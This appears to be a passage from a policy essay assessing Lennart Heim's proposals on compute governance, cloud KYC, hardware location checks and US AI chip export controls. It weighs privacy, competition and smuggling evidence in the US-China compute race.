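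Identifying customers has become harder. Egan and Heim had hoped that a new federal requirement for companies to disclose their ultimate owners would help expose shell companies. According to Steptoe's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting for US Companies* (2026), the Treasury permanently ended that requirement for American companies in August 2026 and plans to delete information that Americans had already submitted.

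### Could the monitoring stay small?

KYC could threaten more people's privacy as algorithms improve, because smaller users will be able to train models that once required a supercomputer. It would not affect many people if it applied only to a few dozen companies spending tens of millions of dollars. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pressed Heim on this point. The episode's introduction describes a future in which a home computer is enough and tracking every dangerous collection of chips "would be both impractical and invasive."

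Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a developer could reach the same capability with 10,000 chips after one year, fewer than 300 after three years, and about eight, which fit in a single server, after five. To keep track of that capability, a regulator would have to extend its monitoring from the largest AI companies to universities, and then to any business with such a server. Efficiency gains may well slow down, but that would only delay the need for wider monitoring.

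Heim's first answer was that training runs using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months involved "less than 100 actors, probably less than 30" worldwide. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. In 2023, this was a good answer to the charge that governments would have to watch everybody. But those runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and many more organizations can probably afford one now.

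It also did not address Wiblin's worry about the future. Heim answered that worry much as he did in his work with Pilz and Brown, saying that the largest developers' lead leaves time to prepare defenses. He added that most people would not want to misuse such models, just as most people do not buy guns to hurt others.

But the defenses could be more invasive than KYC. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would watch the whole internet for dangerous activity. Heim said he did not know whether the future would look like that, but thought defensive systems might be enough, particularly with "good compute monitoring." Buying time is worthwhile if governments use it to prepare, but they will still eventually have to choose between watching many more people and accepting that some dangerous models will go undetected.

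Governments might also extend the monitoring for other reasons. A November 2026 export rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), applies to data centers that provide companies headquartered in China with computing power equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far below the scale of a frontier training run. Cloud companies also hold records that interest intelligence agencies. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also acknowledge that some technical records could reveal details of a customer's data.

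### Who would control access?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023) that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in the few organizations that kept full access to the best models. He was mainly responding to Anderljung's *Frontier AI Regulation* rather than to Heim's work.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, published "Computational Power and AI" the same year. Heim considers compute governance practical because a small group of companies dominates chips and cloud computing. AI Now regards that dominance as the problem and wants competition authorities to reduce it. The two approaches conflict because compute would become harder to govern if antitrust action created dozens of new chip and cloud companies. A government that relied on compute governance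 would therefore have a reason to protect the dominant companies.

Some of Heim's own suggestions show why critics worry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called the cloud "another choke point" and liked that a provider can cut off a customer at any time. He proposed "safe havens of AI compute," secure data centers where people could use powerful chips without taking possession of them. His "most extreme example" was a "compute bank," modeled on proposals for an international nuclear fuel bank. A new international agency would manage data centers around the world and decide who could use them. Such an agency could stop a reckless developer, but it could also stop a competitor or political opponent of whoever controlled it, and anyone it turned away might have no other source of compute.

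Private control would create a conflict of interest, because the biggest cloud companies also develop AI or invest in companies that do. Google would check its own training runs, and Microsoft and Amazon would check those of their partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues wrote that such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." They suggested protecting whistleblowers, requiring more independence between providers and customers, and perhaps using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

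They still expected little effect on competition overall, since the rules would apply only to jobs costing at least tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is plausible for the cost of paperwork, but less reassuring for a new AI company that has to rent chips from a competitor such as Google or Microsoft. The company would have to explain its plans to that competitor, which Netflix doesn't have to do when it rents from Amazon.

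### The proposed safeguards

Sastry and colleagues anticipated these objections in a 2024 paper. They list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and they recommend five safeguards.

The most important safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI. This would protect almost everyone, but only if governments accept that they will lose track of a dangerous capability once it needs little compute. Sastry and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say dangerous small-scale uses will probably need other kinds of policy. But a government that has already built a monitoring system may be less willing to stop tracking such a capability.

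They also recommend methods that preserve privacy. Some AI chips, including the H100, have a protected area that keeps code and data hidden from the cloud company. Heim and colleagues hope customers could use this area to prove one fact, such as having run a required safety test, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

The other three safeguards limit what officials can do. Under them, governments would use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, periodically review which technologies they control, and put legal and procedural limits on every control. Heim and colleagues add that developers should be able to appeal. These protections would help more against a careless regulator than against a government that set out to abuse its power, because that government could repeal them.

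Heim has also studied the unequal distribution of compute. In "The Compute Divide in Machine Learning" (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Heim and others found that academic researchers had fallen behind industry in the research that uses the most compute, especially on large language models. They feared that fewer independent experts could scrutinize those models, and suggested giving academics more access to compute. This would help outsiders study powerful AI but would not give them a say over who may build it, which is Howard's main concern.

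### Checks built into the chips

Another approach is to use *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, which are features built into an AI chip to verify or limit where or how someone uses it. A RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Heim and others (2024) examined two of these. One would require a chip to have a renewable license to keep working, and the other would limit a chip's high-speed connections, as in the design that Sastry and colleagues describe. The same month, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that much of the necessary technology already existed in other products, and that it need not involve secret monitoring of users.

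These designs could protect privacy better than KYC, since a chip can enforce a limit without revealing what its owner is computing. But an expiring license gives its issuer lasting power over a machine someone else has bought.

Heim has been more cautious about such mechanisms than his part in the RAND paper might suggest. He told Wiblin that policymakers "just always love hardware" and expect it to work, and that he has to remind them how poor computer security is. In a 2024 essay he wrote that enthusiasm for hardware mechanisms "should be tempered." He wanted policymakers to start with a threat model (who might do what harm), then work out what assurance they need, and only then choose a mechanism, which may not have to be in hardware.

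Smuggling is a simple example. A buyer in an approved country might send chips on to China, so a government needs assurance that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Either a location check or an inspector's visit could provide it. Knowing the chips' location does not help if the threat is that an approved buyer will train a dangerous model.

Location checks are the hardware policy closest to becoming American law. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 1,500 kilometers away. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted this method, as well as on-site audits and, in some cases, certification by an American company.

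The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips bound for export, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. In mid-November the Senate was still considering adding the bill to its annual defense legislation.

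The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

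The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that checking a chip's location by timing messages protects privacy "without enabling government surveillance." That description fits the check itself, which shows roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing. But Legis1 describes location checks as the first of the security features the bill would require, and later ones might reveal or restrict more.

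IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (December 1, 2026) reported that Nvidia would require specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its chips. The Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits. This makes smuggling harder without a new law from Congress, but it also means that the dominant seller of AI chips will set conditions on how its foreign customers account for chips they already own.

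## What part did Heim play in chip export controls, and do they backfire?

The United States wants to know where its chips end up because it forbids their sale to some countries. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and other advanced AI chips to China, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. Heim had already helped publish data on the growth of training compute, but his main policy papers came later. No public evidence shows that the officials who wrote the controls relied on his work. If he had any influence, it was on how the government enforced and extended them.

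### What Heim added after 2022

According to Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, by mid-2023 anyone could buy banned Nvidia chips on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed targeted checks on who was really using exported chips.

Heim also worked on *remote access*, which means renting chips held in another country through the cloud. The 2022 controls did not cover it. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) described this gap in May. That December, Heim and Egan (2023) answered a question the Commerce Department had put to the public in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, so officials already knew about the gap too. Heim and Egan contributed advice on what to do about it.

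Heim and Egan advised against closing the gap completely. Once a company has exported a chip, the US has little say over who uses it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. They wanted to stop American providers from renting very large amounts of compute to organizations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that face trade restrictions. Providers would use KYC checks to monitor other large customers. Heim and Egan set the threshold at 10^26 operations. They calculated that this much compute would take 48,000 H100s about 60 days and cost at least $350 million to rent.

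They warned that a ban on all Chinese customers would take business from American cloud companies, send customers to countries with looser rules and give China more reason to build its own chips. They also thought the government could wait to tighten the rules, because American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, and Washington would then learn about new dangers in time to act.

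For almost three years the government left the cloud open to Chinese customers but never finished the KYC rule, so it lacked the monitoring that was supposed to make waiting safe. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reported that Chinese companies could still legally rent restricted chips in May 2026, even in data centers inside the United States.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

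In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. All other countries faced a cap, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia," as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) put it.

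Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined performance rating of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Heim and Egan calculated that this was roughly enough for one cluster able to perform 10^26 operations in two months. A country's basic three-year allowance was therefore about enough for one developer at the 2023 frontier, although approved companies could obtain separate licenses. Heim pointed out on a Lawfare podcast with Egan that the framework's controls on model weights did not apply to weights that were already public.

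RAND published Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) the day after the rule came out. He must have been following the rule closely to publish that quickly, but no public evidence shows that he helped design it. His role in explaining the rule is clearer. Harithas (2025), who criticized the rule in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, cited Heim's paper.

Harithas objected that the framework made other countries dependent on Washington, which would decide how many chips they could have and on what conditions. He warned that countries in the middle tier might respond by building a "Third Way," in which they would develop enough of their own technology to be less exposed to American decisions, without trying to match American technology.

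Heim had been open about using chips as leverage. In their 2023 submission, he and Egan wrote that the US could in some cases get countries and companies to follow a KYC scheme through "the threat of withholding US chip exports." They added that the scheme would work best with "goodwill and shared purpose," and suggested starting with partners such as Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore. This approach partly answers Harithas, because a country that helps write the rules has less reason to resent them. But most of the countries capped by the American Diffusion Framework had no part in writing it.

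The caps never took effect. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, about a week before companies had to comply, and promised "much simpler" guidance, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies. BIS did not formally repeal most of the framework until November 2026.

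### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Many critics of the controls oppose the whole strategy and do not mention Heim. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that racing China while denying it as many chips as possible could lead to outcomes far worse than the threat itself. Nvidia argues on commercial grounds that selling chips widely keeps foreign developers tied to American technology, which implies that developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will learn to use a competitor's chips.

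There is some evidence for this. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models, noted that Chinese chip production had accelerated under the controls. Chinese developers had begun running models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and training a few on domestic chips. The timing alone doesn't show that the controls caused this, since Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry well before 2022. But Heim can hardly dismiss the mechanism, because he and Egan had used it to argue against a blanket ban on cloud access.

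A ChinaTalk reader asked Heim how to weigh the boost to Chinese chipmaking against the benefit of keeping China dependent for longer. Heim argued elsewhere that China could not yet make enough chips for the boost to matter much. In August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025), he said Huawei planned to make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while Nvidia was sending China 700,000 to 1 million H20s, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls. Huawei's software was also years behind.

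Later forecasts support him on quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI, which Heim co-founded, looked at high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Together, these figures imply that Huawei's total computing power would rise from about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028.

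These forecasts depend on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept China's leading manufacturer on an older production process. They are weaker evidence of whether banning the sale of finished chips was wise.

The Trump administration tested that question when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and the government would take 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors strict controls. If China had turned to its own chips only because it could not buy American ones, its companies should have bought as many H200s as they could. But Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in late February that Nvidia had not sold any. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said Beijing was blocking purchases to keep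 investment "focused on their own domestic industry," according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026), which also mentioned reports of delays in American licensing. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* explained that Beijing did let a few important AI developers buy H200s. By November, about 40,000 had entered mainland China.

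ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the debate within China, helps explain the hesitation. Supporters of buying H200s wanted to speed up Chinese AI. Others feared becoming dependent on US chips again. In April 2025, the US government had stopped H20 sales without warning, which exposed companies that had built their systems around the chip.

Critics can cite this episode as evidence that China learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers. But it also gives Heim a reason to doubt Nvidia's remedy, because Beijing pursued self-sufficiency even when it could buy better chips.

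### DeepSeek and the argument about total compute

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Some went further and argued that the shortage of chips had made Chinese developers more inventive. Hugging Face thought the shortage had probably motivated many of their innovations. Chan told a House committee on China that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had redesigned part of its model to use much less computing power and memory on long texts. Alibaba had compressed its models by storing their numbers less precisely.

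Heim gave his fullest reply in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which ChinaTalk published that April and RAND reposted. He blamed DeepSeek's rise on the design of the first controls, arguing that mistakes in the 2022 rules had let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, including the H800. R1 therefore did not show what a Chinese company could do without advanced American chips.

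Heim mainly argued that a country does not need the most compute to train one excellent model. He compared chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make many products, experiment as much or sell as widely. Similarly, China could concentrate its chips on a few important training runs, while the US could support more AI companies and run their models for far more people. He suggested thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on how much compute a country has.

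A chart in the article showed the United States with 77 percent of total compute capacity and China with 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one, although the text gives the gap as "roughly 10 times." The argument works with either figure, but it would weaken if the gap closed much further.

Heim also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, so a strong Chinese model does not refute him. But this prediction was a large concession. The controls were meant partly to slow China's military use of AI, and for some dangerous purposes a government may need only one very good model and enough chips to run it. A large American lead in total compute would do little to prevent such uses.

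### Smuggled and rented chips

Heim's argument also assumes that the controls keep most American chips away from Chinese companies. In 2025 he thought smuggling typically involved "tens of thousands of units" and that a failure at TSMC had mattered far more. TSMC had made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei. Heim estimated that the dies gave China as much computing power as 1 million H100s.

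Estimates of smuggling have since grown. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) examined the largest known case. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) gave a total for restricted Nvidia chips in China, based on data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis.

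| Chips | Estimate | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| All restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis's own data |
| Chips that a former Megaspeed executive reportedly helped move into China | About 240,000 | Based on two people who know her; may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases |
| Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find in its first audit | About 50,000 | Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them; Megaspeed denies smuggling |
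| H200s that entered China under US licenses | About 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |

1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million chips at the power use per chip of the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster that Heim and his co-authors described in 2024, or fewer if they were newer models that draw more power. Heim's figure for smuggling now looks far too low. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in early December that the company had broken no trade laws.

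Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until November. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The smuggling is the best evidence for critics who consider the controls ineffective. Heim would blame enforcement, as he did in 2025, when he summed up a series of such failures as "too little, too late." He had recommended end-user checks two years earlier, so he has some right to complain. Still, the controls have to be judged by how governments actually enforce them. However, the smuggling weakens another criticism, because Chinese companies would not go to such trouble for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were good enough and available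 in large numbers.

Smuggled and rented chips don't erase the American lead either. Even if Heim's 12 percent estimate of China's share of compute left them all out, doubling that share would still leave the US with about three times as much compute as China.

In November 2026, during the scandal over Megaspeed, the government finally restricted remote access to chips. Sellers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that serves Chinese companies above the rule's limit of about 760 H100s. Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license. Overseas data centers with such customers must also identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported.

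Heim and Egan had proposed identity checks of this kind, but there is no sign that their paper prompted the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The rule is also much stricter than their proposal. At the speed they assumed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They had allowed for tighter limits once models became more dangerous, but had also warned that a broad ban could push China toward its own chips.

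The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Singapore, which Heim and Egan had wanted as an early partner, is now on a list of countries where the US sees a high risk of smuggling. Before the rule, Tan warned that such controls would cost host countries revenue and give the US more authority over infrastructure within their borders.

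### Does less compute still hold China back?

Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors as Chinese developers faced export controls and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Such a gap would fit Heim's 2025 suggestion that the controls might hurt China more as training clusters grew, since China would need far more of its weaker chips to keep up. Critics could answer that nine months is a small lead after four years of controls. Either way, strong Chinese models do not show that China can manage without American chips. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes this. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips and reportedly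 used them for some of its training. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not say whether that training included pre-training, the most expensive stage.

Heim's main claim was that a shortage of compute would limit China's ability to sell AI services and chips abroad. Testing it requires looking at how widely each country's AI is used. The evidence on chips supports him. Tan found that Chinese suppliers had a severe shortage of AI chips to export, which makes it harder for other countries to switch away from Nvidia.

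The evidence on models weakens Heim's case more. Bresnick (2026) argued in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. When a developer publishes a model's weights, customers can run it on their own computers or rent someone else's, so China does not have to supply the compute. Heim's comparison with factories does not hold here, because a manufacturer cannot have its competitor's factories make its products.

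In *China is betting on spreading AI*, written for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the economist Choyleva (2026) suggested that China's ability to deploy AI widely may matter more to Asia than who has the smartest new model. Heim agrees that deployment matters most, but he expected it to favor the United States.

Even RAND, where Heim had made his case, has since published a different approach. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommended that the US recalibrate its export controls and increase support for American open models, so that developers abroad would have an alternative to Chinese ones.
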